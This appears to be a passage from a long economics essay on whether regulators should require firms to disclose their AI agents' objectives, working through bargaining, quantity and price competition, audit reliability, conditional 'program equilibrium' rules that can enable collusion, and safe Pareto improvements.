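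However, the same paper found that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, and that it can waste almost all of the surplus. Hidden toughness might also work if opponents have learned to expect it. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its opponent is tough. It can offer 70 and be sure of 30, or hold out for an even split and get 50 from a plain opponent but nothing from a tough one. Offering 70 is better if more than 40 per cent of opponents are tough. In such a market, a tough agent could collect 70 without proving that it is tough, so the even split would be the wrong benchmark. Disclosure could even reduce the number of failed deals by showing which agents were willing to share equally.

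The example also assumes that talks between two tough agents fail permanently. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random, so two tough sides wait until one of them can move and then reach a deal. This makes toughness less risky, so principals choose it more often. Suppose two tough agents eventually settle and each gets the equivalent of 10 after subtracting the loss from the delay. The probability that a principal sends a tough agent rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and each side's expected share falls from 42 to 40. If the settlement were worth 30 to each, every principal would send a tough agent and all of them would get 30. A regulator who offered quick mediation for deadlocked agents could therefore leave both sides worse off.

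The outcome also depends on how the principal makes its agent tough. Fershtman and Judd briefly consider managers who always split the gains from trade, and suggest that an owner could do better by raising what its manager receives if talks fail. If A's agent gets a credit of 40 for walking away, only 60 of the 100 counts as a gain. The agents split that equally, and A ends up with 70, the same as if its agent had refused to accept less than 70. If B's agent has the same credit, the agents split the remaining 20 and settle on 50 each, whereas two agents that each refused less than 70 would reach no deal. With credits, talks fail only if the two credits add up to more than 100. If a register described both kinds of agent simply as "tough", readers could not tell which kind would reach a deal when both sides use it.

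Finally, a bargaining partner who can read an agent's objective may still be unable to verify it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not necessarily let a partner check what the agent will do in a specific negotiation. If the partner remains unconvinced, disclosing a tough objective leads to the same failed deal as hiding it.

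### Telling which case a market resembles

A regulator can narrow down the likely effect of disclosure with a few checks.

1. Find out what happens if the two sides don't agree. If neither can earn anything from the transaction without the other's consent, start with the bargaining example and ask who will disclose first.
2. If the firms are rivals selling to the same customers, find out what each firm's agent controls and which decisions are hard to reverse.
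3. Look for times when one firm became more aggressive for reasons of its own, such as opening a more efficient factory. If its rival retreated, the quantity example is the better guide, and if its rival matched the aggression, the price example is.
4. List the objectives that firms could adopt under the rule, including rewards linked to a rival's results, and repeat the calculation for each.

The second check can mislead because firms that post prices don't always compete like the two in the example. Hotels, for instance, change their room rates daily but cannot quickly add rooms. According to *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield cournot outcomes*, when firms fix their capacity first and then compete on price, the result can be the same as if they had chosen quantities. A regulator who looked only at the posted rates would expect disclosure to raise prices when it might lower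 them.

The answer may also differ between two firms in the same market. Miller and Pazgal show that the direction in which an owner distorts its agent's objective depends on what the rival's agent sets, not on what its own agent sets. If firm A sets a price and firm B sets a quantity, A's owner wants an aggressive agent so that B will produce less, while B's owner may want a restrained one so that A will keep its price high. The answer can also vary between decisions. Firms that match each other's prices might still cut their advertising when a rival advertises more, so their owners would encourage their agents to advertise heavily.

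The third check relies on past behaviour, which is easy to misread. Two petrol stations may raise their prices on the same day because crude oil has become more expensive, without either responding to the other. Even a real response reflects the objectives that agents had at the time. In the price-setting example, a weight on the rival's profit made each agent follow its rival's price more closely, so a response measured before a disclosure rule may be smaller than the response after it.

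It is also risky to infer the type of market from whether firms support the rule, because a disclosed objective may reveal more than the distortion. An instruction to treat a unit cost of 40 as 28 also reveals the true cost to rivals. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, studied firms with private information about costs or demand. Firms that set prices would agree in advance to share what they knew about demand but not about costs, while firms that chose quantities would agree to share what they knew about costs but not about demand. Price-setting firms might therefore oppose a rule that would help them raise prices, because they would have to publish their costs.

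## Checking whether a disclosed objective can be relied on

The examples so far assume that rivals believe a firm's published objective. But the firm could publish one objective and give its agent another, or change the objective after publishing it. Even if the firm is honest, its agent might not pursue the published objective. Firms might publish their objectives without a disclosure rule, but a rule can help with some of these problems.

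### What a mandate adds to voluntary disclosure

In the quantity market, owners had reason to publish their objectives even when disclosure was not required. If firm B has published its distorted objective, firm A earns 288 by publishing the same one and 256 by leaving its agent undistorted. A will therefore publish as long as doing so costs less than 32.

Hughes and Williams (2008), in *Commitments and disclosure in oligopolies*, studied any commitment that changes how much a firm wants to produce, such as managers' pay, debt, research spending and forward contracts (sales agreed in advance). Bagnoli and Watts noted that firms in this model disclose voluntarily if disclosure costs them little. When firms use commitments only to gain an advantage, disclosure leads to what Hughes and Williams call "Stackelberg warfare", in which each firm tries to be the leader its rival must adjust to.

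Most commitments also serve other purposes. Forward contracts protect a firm against a fall in price, so signing more of them to deter a rival may leave the firm with the wrong amount of protection. Hughes and Williams find that this trade-off disappears as the number of commitment devices grows large, presumably because a firm can then adjust each one only slightly. The owner of an AI agent has several such devices, including the reward function, the prompt, spending limits and the list of permitted actions. A disclosure rule that covered only the reward function would leave the others available.

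In their setting, disclosure raises social welfare. It also does so in the quantity example, where total surplus rose from 1,600 to 1,728. It lowers welfare in the price-setting example, where customers lost 43 and the firms gained only 20.

Mandatory disclosure may also have a larger effect in the price-setting market. An owner there gains only 1.1 from its own disclosed distortion, while its rival gains 8.9. If filing costs 5, neither owner will disclose voluntarily. If a rule forces both to file, each earns 247 after the filing cost, up from 242. The mandate would then raise prices in a way the firms could not have achieved separately.

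Disclosing facts about the market is different from disclosing commitments. In Darrough's model, firms that choose quantities would not agree to share what they know about demand, but they and their customers might be better off if a regulator required them to share it. A filing that includes a demand forecast as well as an objective could therefore be useful for reasons unrelated to strategic delegation.

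Where firms would publish their agents' objectives anyway, a mandate matters mainly because it can bring verification and penalties for false statements. Suppose A falsely claims that its agent gets a bonus of 60 for each unit sold. If B's agent believed this, it would expect A to sell 60 units and push the price down to 40, so it would sell nothing. A's agent could then sell 30 units at 70 and earn 900. Without verification or penalties, any firm could make the same claim, so B should ignore it. Bloomfield's evidence that rivals would not have trusted voluntary pay disclosures fits this reasoning.

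Rivals can be badly hurt if they believe a false report. Michael Armstrong, who ran the American telephone company AT&T from 1997 to 2002, blamed accounting fraud at its competitor WorldCom for AT&T's inability to compete and its eventual break-up, though he had an obvious interest in that explanation. *Oligopoly, Disclosure, and Earnings Management* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2010) uses his claim to motivate a model of whether firms bias their disclosures to gain an advantage over competitors.

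The fine for a false filing must be larger when detection is less likely. If both firms in the quantity market have published 28, A gains 36 by secretly returning its agent to profit maximisation. With a one in ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 360 to deter A, and A earns only 288 when it complies. In the price-setting market, the gain from cheating is about 1.1, so a fine of 12 would be enough at the same detection rate.

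### Why rivals need to observe the commitment

In the quantity market, a secret distortion was unprofitable because B kept selling the same amount. This is the reasoning behind Katz's result that, under certain conditions, hidden contracts do not commit a principal.

Katz thought real contracts would typically fail his conditions. A clause an owner adopts only to motivate a manager or share risk with them can also commit the manager in dealings with rivals. Similarly, if most retailers buy the same AI pricing agent and it is known to favour market share by default, rivals could allow for that without reading anyone's settings.

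Observation can also be imperfect, as when an auditor occasionally misjudges an agent. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error can remove the advantage of committing first. In his example, a leader can expand or produce its ordinary amount, and a follower can retreat or hold firm. The table lists the leader's payoff first and uses Bagwell's numbers as reproduced by Turocy (2016) in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

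| | Follower retreats | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| **Leader stays ordinary** | 6 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, it retreats when the leader expands (earning 2 rather than 1) and holds firm when the leader stays ordinary (earning 4 rather than 3). The leader therefore expands and earns 5. If the follower can't see the choice, the leader does better by staying ordinary whatever the follower does, so the follower holds firm and both earn 4.

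Now suppose the follower gets a signal that is right 99 per cent of the time, and that neither side randomises.

1. If the follower is sure that the leader will expand, it treats a signal of "ordinary" as a mistake and retreats anyway.
2. Since the follower retreats whatever the signal, the leader can stay ordinary and earn 6 instead of 5. The follower's belief was therefore wrong, and expansion cannot be an equilibrium.
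3. If the follower is sure that the leader will stay ordinary, it treats a signal of "expand" as a mistake and holds firm.
4. The leader then earns 4 by staying ordinary and 3 by expanding. It stays ordinary, as the follower expected, so this is an equilibrium.

The leader gets 4, as if there were no signal, because a follower who is already certain has no use for evidence. Similarly, a rival that was certain about A's objective would blame any surprising audit result on the auditor.

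### Why a small error may not matter

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. Suppose the leader expands 99 per cent of the time. A signal of "ordinary" is then equally likely to be a misread expansion (0.99 × 0.01) or a correctly read ordinary choice (0.01 × 0.99). With these payoffs the follower prefers to retreat if expansion is more likely than not, so at even odds it is indifferent.

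If it retreats after 49 per cent of such signals, the leader earns the same from either choice and has no reason to stop randomising. The leader's average payoff is then 4.99, almost what it would get if its commitment were perfectly visible. The same calculation for less accurate signals gives the following results.

| Accuracy of the signal | How often the leader expands | Leader's average payoff |
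|---|---|---|
| 100% | Always | 5.00 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | Up to 75% | 4.50 |

When accuracy falls below 75 per cent, this equilibrium disappears and the leader gets a payoff of only 4. The threshold depends on Bagwell's payoffs and would differ in another market, but it suggests that a moderately reliable audit could support a commitment.

The ordinary outcome is also an equilibrium, and theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection method that picks the equilibrium close to full commitment. But Schlag (2001) analysed the game using many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all of them allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

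People given a similar game mostly learned to commit. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had economics students play five rounds, each against a different opponent. When signals were 99 per cent accurate, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. With 90 per cent accuracy, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise seemed to discourage leaders at first, so a new register might have less effect in its early months than later.

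Commitment can also keep its value without randomising if the leader knows something the follower doesn't, a possibility Giovanni Maggi explored in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). In Bagwell's example, suppose one leader in ten always stays ordinary for private reasons, and the rest expand. With a 99 per cent accurate signal, a report of "ordinary" is now eleven times as likely to be right as wrong, so the follower believes it. A leader free to choose then earns 4.98 on average by expanding and 4.02 by staying ordinary, so it expands.

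Bagwell's result is less worrying for a disclosure rule than it first appears, because real firms differ in their costs, stocks and plans, and a rival is rarely certain what objective another firm has chosen. The result also seems less worrying with several firms. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that when the noise is small, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation is approximately an equilibrium outcome, except in games with specially chosen payoffs.

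The cost of reading a filing raises a similar difficulty. A rival that is certain of what it will find won't pay to look, and a firm that knows nobody is looking has no reason to keep its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity and price competition, even a small cost of observing the leader makes payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. The result weakens if players are not fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can pay for a more or less precise signal. Making filings free and easy for software to read would be an inexpensive precaution whether or not commitment is this fragile in practice.

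### When an unseen objective still matters

Some distorted objectives can work even if nobody outside the firm reads them. For example, an incumbent firm might earn 6 if a rival stays out of its market, 3 if it shares the market and 1 if it fights the rival on price. The rival would get 0 by staying out, 2 if the incumbent shares and −1 if the incumbent fights. An agent maximising the incumbent's profit would share, so the rival would enter.

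Now suppose the incumbent deducts 3 from its agent's score for sharing. The agent would score 0 for sharing and 1 for fighting, so it would fight. A rival would stay out if it could read this objective, or if it could not read it but expected it. The incumbent would then have no reason to remove the deduction, because its agent would never have to fight.

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* (Gerratana and Koçkesen) uses a game of this form to compare observable and hidden contracts. The hidden contract works because it costs the incumbent nothing as long as the rival stays out. In the quantity market, by contrast, an agent with a hidden distortion oversells in every period, which cost A's owner 36.

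Bagnoli and Watts read a group of papers, including Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), as showing that owners can benefit from delegation even when rivals cannot observe the contract. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Kockesen and Ok (2004) studied cases where only one side can delegate. They found that delegation may arise purely for strategic reasons, and that under some restrictions on what the other side believes and does, it is the only equilibrium outcome. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) finds that when both sides can sign contracts, a wide range of outcomes is possible, including any equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself.

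Rivals in these models need to know that a firm can delegate, even if they cannot see the terms. Bagnoli and Watts consider it natural to assume that rivals know this. A rule that only required firms to label decisions made by AI agents could therefore have some strategic effect without revealing the agents' objectives.

In markets where firms compete mostly by making threats, agents' objectives may already be distorted before a disclosure rule begins. A comparison with profit-maximising agents may therefore overstate the rule's effect, as it may for agents that learn from their rivals' sales.

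### Secret changes after filing

A commitment fails if the firm can cancel it before having to honor it. Suppose that, instead of changing its agent's score, the incumbent promised to pay an outside party 3 if it shared the market. If the rival enters anyway, the incumbent earns 1 by fighting and the outside party gets nothing. The incumbent can offer the outside party 1 for release from the contract, then share the market and keep 2, which leaves both of them better off. A rival that foresees this deal will enter.

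Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that the commitment can survive only if something obstructs renegotiation. One obstacle is that the outside party may not know the incumbent's costs, so it cannot tell how much the incumbent would gain from being released. They cite Dewatripont (1988) and Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) as earlier work on this kind of obstacle. This obstacle protects only some commitments, and in their version of the entry game, an incumbent with much to gain from sharing will still get out of a promise to fight.

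An AI agent offers even less protection, since its owner can rewrite the prompt without asking anyone. The agent has no payment to lose and no private information to bargain with. Any obstacle to a rewrite has to come from outside, such as a custodian who holds the approved version or a notice period before changes take effect. A notice period works only if it gives rivals time to respond. A day might be enough for firms that reprice hourly but too short for firms that plan production a year ahead.

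Fear of losing credibility could also discourage secret changes, but in the quantity market this depends on whether distrust falls on one firm or on the whole register. If rivals stop believing A's filings but still believe B's, B's owner will choose the larger distortion that is best against an undistorted rival, and A's profit will fall from 288 to 225. If the scandal makes everyone distrust the whole register, both firms will return to maximising profit and each earn 400, so a firm might even welcome the scandal.

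### Misreporting to one's own agent

A firm may have reason to give its agent a false objective even if rivals never see it. Kolumbus and Nisan's work on learning agents raised the possibility that users gain by giving their own software false information. Dube's July 2026 preprint, *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general condition for when they do. The most a user can gain by misreporting is the gap between what the agent achieves when told the truth and the best it would achieve under any other description, so honesty is best only if that gap is zero.

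Suppose a simple agent bids whatever value its principal reports for an item worth 200, against a single competing bid that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a principal who truthfully reports 200 gains nothing by winning. A principal who reports 100 wins a third of the time and gains 100 each time, for an average gain of 33 per auction. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid, this agent's principal does best to report the true value. Dube notes that Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse for agents that learn by regret minimisation, whose users do best to be honest in first-price auctions.

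The firm wants the item as much as before and set the filed value at 100 to correct for a crude agent, but a rival reading the filing might conclude that the firm had little interest in the item. An instruction can therefore look distorted even when the agent's behaviour serves the principal's real interest.

Dube also tested 25 language models from five providers in first-price auctions. The models usually arrived at the strategy of bidding half the client's value. Dube then applied a cap, which he did not disclose to the model, that counted only 40 per cent of any part of a bid above 40. With a true value of 200, a model would bid 100 and the cap would reduce this to 64, for an average gain of 29. If the client instead claimed a value of 380, the model would bid 190 and the cap would reduce this to 100, raising the average gain to 33.

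For all 25 models, honest reporting left the client worse off on average, and the best report overstated the value by 1.2 to 1.8 times. Dube chose the cap and used a very simple auction, so the test doesn't measure how often real safety filters create this problem. But it shows why a filing should describe any limits placed on an agent as well as its instructions, because someone who saw only the claim of 380 would expect a much more aggressive bidder.

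The effect of a limit also depends on where it operates. When five of the models chose from a menu of permitted bids instead, four picked the best one, so their clients had nothing to gain from lying. Under a hard limit of 40 on every bid, clients also had no reason to lie, but they lost an average of 16 because the best bid was unavailable. Dube proves that when a limit moves an agent away from its best action, either the principal has a reason to misreport or that action becomes unavailable. A regulator who wants honest filings might therefore prefer agents that choose among permitted actions over agents whose choices are altered afterwards.

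### Behaviour that departs from the instruction

Even an honest and complete instruction may not determine what an agent does. In another of Dube's tests, five models received the formula for the cap and had to allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost perfectly. GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash overcorrected, and their clients averaged 9 to 14 less than the best available result. More capable models may avoid this mistake, but two firms could still file identical instructions and run agents that behave quite differently.

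A regulator could test behaviour directly. Dube proposes a certificate that gives an upper limit, estimated from a sample of cases, on how much a principal could gain by misreporting to its agent. Calculating the gain exactly can be impractical for an agent that accepts open-ended prompts, because there are so many possible descriptions. The certificate applies to one version of the agent and lapses if that version changes.

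An agent need not be retested after every small update. In Dube's formula, an update raises the possible gain by at most twice the number of agents, times the largest change in any agent's action, times the sensitivity of payoffs to those changes. With two agents and a sensitivity of 1, an update that moves actions by at most 0.5 could add up to 2 to the gain. An auditor could set an allowance for such increases in advance and retest once their total exceeds it. The auditor would have to know about the updates, however. If a provider changes its model without notice, its customers are left with an uncertified agent and may not know it.

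This certificate would do more to reassure the firm using the agent than to reassure its rivals. It shows how well honest instructions work, but Dube describes certifying which objective an agent actually pursues as an open problem. Behavioural tests can narrow down the possible objectives, but an agent may behave differently in situations the auditor didn't try. Dube also assumes that the platform runs the system it published, which a rival would want someone to check.

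### What a filing must establish

Before changing its own behaviour, a sensible rival would want a filing to establish the following:

1. **The whole system.** The filing identifies the model version, instructions, spending limits and filters, along with anything the developer or platform added that affects the decision.
2. **Actual use.** The agent described is the one making decisions in this market, and staff cannot quietly override it.
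3. **Matching behaviour.** Someone independent has tested the agent in situations like those the rival will face, and has published how often the tests give a wrong answer.
4. **Duration.** The objective will stay in place until the rival has responded, and the firm must announce any change early enough to matter.
5. **No side deals.** The firm has no other contract, bonus or arrangement that cancels the effect of the objective.
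6. **A costly lie.** The expected penalty for a false filing is larger than the profit from it.
7. **A reader.** Rivals can find and understand the filing cheaply, and the firm has reason to think they will.

A weakness in one item can undo the others. Even a perfect test of an agent gives a rival no reason to retreat if the firm replaces the agent the next day. Some items also matter more in some markets than in others. Penalties matter less in the price-setting example, while a threat to fight a new entrant depends heavily on the objective staying in place after entry.

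### Better verification makes distortion more profitable

A filing that passed all these tests would help a firm prove that its agent had no hidden bias against customers, but it would also help the firm influence rivals more effectively. Suppose only A distorts its agent's objective in the quantity market, and B's agent is unsure whether A's agent has the filed objective or is maximising profit. B then cuts its sales by a third of A's cut in perceived cost, multiplied by the probability it gives to the filing being true. The table shows the truthful filing that earns A's owner the most.

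| Probability B gives to the filing being true | A's best cut in perceived cost | A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 400.4 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 411 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 440 |
| 100% | 15 | 450 |

An audit programme that raised B's confidence from 10 to 90 per cent would make A's best distortion about ten times as large. If both owners distort and are equally confident in each other, the cut is about 6.5 at 50 per cent confidence and 12 at full confidence. More reliable filings would therefore lower prices further in this market and raise them further in the price-setting market.

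Verification could also help two firms give up distortion together, which in the quantity market would raise the price their customers pay. A regulator could avoid helping the firms in either way by keeping the audit results confidential, but an honest firm would then have no independent proof to show its customers.

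## Checking whether agents can condition on one another's objectives

In the quantity market, disclosing simple objectives left the two owners in a prisoner's dilemma. With a conditional objective, an owner could instead tell its agent to hold back if the rival's agent has the same instruction, and to sell heavily otherwise. Aggression would then cost the rival money, and both firms could earn more than they did with hidden objectives.

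### From observable contracts to matching programs

Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model let owners reward their managers only for a mix of profit and sales. In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied delegation more generally, assuming that everyone knows the agents' contracts. They proved that any Pareto optimal outcome, one where no player can gain without another losing, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody would want to abandon their plan at any later stage. Their example was a similar market. Only the two owners count as players in it, so an outcome can be Pareto optimal even if it is very bad for customers.

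In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, players use computer programs instead of managers. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program as text before choosing an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. Each can submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. If one programmer submits this program, the other will be refused and end up worse off by submitting anything else, so both share even though they interact only once.

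His general theorem uses a longer program of the same kind, which contains an action for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. The punishment holds the deviator to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Any result that the players can reach by acting independently can then be an equilibrium, provided it gives each of them at least this minimum. The proof assumes that the players use an agreed programming language, that every program eventually stops, and that the submitted programs actually choose the actions.

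### Matching rules in the quantity market

Suppose each owner publishes the same rule for its agent: sell 15 units if the rival's disclosed objective contains this rule, and 30 units otherwise. The agents then sell 30 units in total at a price of 70, and each owner earns 450, so together the owners earn as much as a monopolist would.

If B's owner leaves out the rule, A's agent sells 30 units. B's best response is to sell 15 units at a price of 55, which earns it 225. A loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because it still earns 450 from selling 30 units at a profit of 15 each. Neither owner gains by dropping the rule.

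| | Hidden objectives | Disclosed simple objectives | Disclosed conditional objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold by each firm | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Price | 60 | 52 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | 400 | 288 | 450 |
| Consumer surplus | 800 | 1,152 | 450 |
| Total surplus | 1,600 | 1,728 | 1,350 |

Disclosure ends the owners' dilemma. Each firm gains 50 compared with the hidden-objective benchmark, but customers lose 350. A regulator who searched the filings for sales bonuses would find none and might think the rule had worked.

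The firms need better verification here than with simple objectives. If B published the rule but secretly sold 22.5 units, it would earn about 506, a gain of 56. The same kind of cheating gained only 36 when both firms had published simple objectives.

Banning references to a rival's objective would not always prevent high prices. In the earlier price-setting example, two agents came close to the monopoly price with objectives that combined both firms' profits with a bonus for each unit sold.

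### What a conditional commitment can refer to

Commitments that depend on each other can be circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Their model avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, a shop could promise to match its rival's posted price, which is in the advert and doesn't depend on anyone's reply.

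Price matching also shows that conditional commitments can hurt customers even without AI. A shop that cuts its price wins no customers from a rival that automatically matches the cut. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that price-matching promises make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

Their theorem applies to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. They prove that a single set of commitment devices can support every feasible result that gives each player at least the minimum it could secure against a hostile opponent. Commitment is voluntary in the model, so either player can decline to use a device and act privately. The other player's device then cannot react to that action.

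Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one also covers results that need a shared coin toss. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If each player's program randomises separately, the best equal result is an average of about 3.1 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way.

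The players can toss the coin without a referee. Each submits a sealed 1 or 2. One player wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. Neither can improve its odds if the other picks at random. Two builders could use the same method to decide which one makes a serious bid for a road contract, and neither filing would show the winner in advance.

The general result in *Observable Contracts* is narrower. According to Kalai and colleagues, it covers outcomes that both players prefer to some equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Two firms selling 15 units each qualify, because they earn 450 instead of 400. The result does not apply to games with no such equilibrium.

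### Restraint that helps outsiders

Matching rules raise prices in the quantity market because firms hold back output that customers want. In other settings, agents may hold back activity that benefits only the firm that wins.

Suppose two haulage firms want the same unloading slot at a port, worth 400 to either firm. Their agents compete by sending automated requests, and each firm's chance of getting the slot equals its share of the total spent on requests. When objectives are hidden, each firm spends 100, wins half the time and nets 100 on average. If each 1 spent also slows the booking system and costs other users 0.5, those users lose 100 in total.

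Disclosing simple objectives would not reduce this waste. Whether A's agent visibly committed to spending 64 or 144, B's agent would do best to spend 96, and A's average profit would fall from 100 to 96. Neither owner has a reason to change its agent's objective if the other doesn't.

With a conditional objective, each agent could spend 20 if the rival has the same rule and 100 otherwise. Each firm would still win half the time but earn 180, and an owner who dropped the rule could earn at most 100. Other users' losses would fall from 100 to 20. Nobody would pay a higher price, because one of the two firms gets the slot either way.

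The wording of this rule is almost the same as in the quantity market, so a regulator can't tell from the text alone whether it is harmful. The regulator also needs to know what the agents are holding back and who would have benefited from it. Tennenholtz's disk space example is harmless because the public gets more storage when both programs cooperate. Advertising is harder to judge. Two firms that agree to advertise less might save money they were spending to cancel out each other's ads, or they might keep customers from hearing about a cheaper product.

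### Many possible outcomes

Conditional rules can support outcomes that are bad for the firms as well as good ones. Suppose the rules require each agent to sell 60 units if the two rules don't match. This pushes the price down to the unit cost of 40, so a firm that drops its rule earns nothing. If matching rules require each agent to sell 28 units, each firm earns 112. This is much less than with no rule, but neither owner can gain by dropping the rule. If the rules require each agent to sell 2 units, each firm again earns 112, but consumer surplus is only 8.

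Firms may also disagree about how to share the gains. With the original threat to sell 30 units, a rule under which A sells 20 and B sells 10 earns them 600 and 300. The reverse split is just as stable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that even binding joint commitments don't solve this problem if the players disagree about what would happen without those commitments. Each player may expect the outcome it prefers, or pretend to.

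Firms are more likely to reach an agreement if they can talk beforehand, and a disclosure rule could give them an opportunity to talk. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studied a quantity market in which owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before those contracts become common knowledge. The owners can then coordinate on any market outcome that earns them at least as much as ordinary strategic delegation, including the one that maximises their joint profit. In the example used here, each owner would earn 288 under ordinary strategic delegation and 450 if they maximised joint profit and split it equally. A regulator that let firms revise draft filings after seeing each other's might therefore help them to collude.

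### Matching text and matching behaviour

Exact text matching is fragile. Suppose each owner wants to sell 15 units, but one writes "fifteen" and the other writes "15". Neither agent finds its own rule in the other's filing, so each sells 30 units. The price falls to 40, neither firm makes a profit, and their customers gain a surplus of 1,800. A software update that changed a version number in the text could have the same effect.

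Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing its text. Such a program treats two opponents alike if they act alike, so the difference between "fifteen" and "15" would not matter. But two programs that each run the other could keep doing so forever. One solution is for each program to have a small, random chance of cooperating without running the other, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

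The fragility of matching rules gives customers some accidental protection, which a disclosure rule could remove. If a regulator required every firm to use the same machine-readable form, the firms would no longer have to agree on wording. The form would make filings easier to audit, but it would also make matching rules easier to write.

### Threats that use the same mechanism

A firm can use a conditional objective to make demands as well as to offer cooperation. Suppose A files first and instructs its agent to sell 28 units if B files a binding order to sell only 2, and to sell 60 otherwise. B earns 60 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so it gives in and A earns 840. Disclosure makes this threat effective because B can read it before choosing its own objective.

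If both firms file such threats at the same time, neither finds the order it demanded in the other's filing, so each agent puts 60 units on the market. Buyers would take only 100 of these 120 units even at a price of zero, so each firm loses the 2,400 it spent on production. Owners might expect their rivals to back down, as in the bargaining example, but they lose far more here if the rivals don't.

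One way to limit extortion is to allow agreements but not punishments. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, by Celik and Peters, describes a model in which players can bind their actions only if everyone agrees, and any disagreement returns them all to the original game. If the original game were the quantity market with hidden objectives, B could reject A's demand and still earn 400. But the firms could also agree to sell 15 units each, since each would then earn 450. A ban on punishments would therefore protect a weaker firm from threats, but it would not stop the firms from colluding against customers.

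### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever the original outcome would have been. Players can therefore benefit without first agreeing on what that outcome would be.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) explains that in the original version of safe Pareto improvements, principals jointly agree to give their representatives objectives that differ from their own. The aim is to change how a conflict ends without changing who is likely to win it. To be sure that the other's representative follows its new objective, each principal needs a detailed view of how that representative makes decisions. Such transparency may be possible for software, but it is hard to imagine for a committee of people.

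Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this requirement with a "token game". The players first commit to take particular real actions depending on what moves they write down in the game. They then write down their moves, which have no effect in themselves. An observer can then check whether the players kept the commitment.

In an example from their 2026 paper, two players can each dare or swerve. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they lose 9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, whatever the first player does. The second player would never concede, because swerving always gives that player more.

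The players can still use the concession if they agree to share its proceeds. They commit to converting the moves they write down into real actions and payments that bring each player's result halfway to 5. A payoff of 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, -9 becomes -2, and 5 stays the same. Since each outcome is now at least as good for both players as the original, they can accept the scheme even if each expects to be the one who dares successfully.

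This reasoning assumes that players ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs. An AI agent whose choices depended on how a prompt described the options would break the second assumption, and its principal could end up worse off.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, constructs programs that "renegotiate" when their default actions would lead to an inefficient result. For any given pair of defaults, both players do at least as well as they would without renegotiation. But it is important to keep the incentives the same, because principals who expect renegotiation might choose tougher defaults, as they did in the earlier bargaining example when two tough agents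 could eventually settle.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest a way around this using an outside investor. In the same bargaining example, the principals could agree that if both choose to be tough, the deal will go ahead but the investor will receive the whole 100. Both principals still get nothing, so toughness is as risky as before. Both are tough 16 per cent of the time, so the investor should be willing to pay up to 16 in advance, which the principals share. If the investor pays the full 16, each principal's average payoff rises from 42 to 50, and the retailer's customers get the product every time.

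The sale must not affect how the principals play. They cannot commit to being tough before the sale, since that would make a payout more likely and so raise the price. They also should not learn the price until afterwards. Filing their agents' objectives before the sale could therefore ruin the scheme. The investor must also have no influence over the negotiation.

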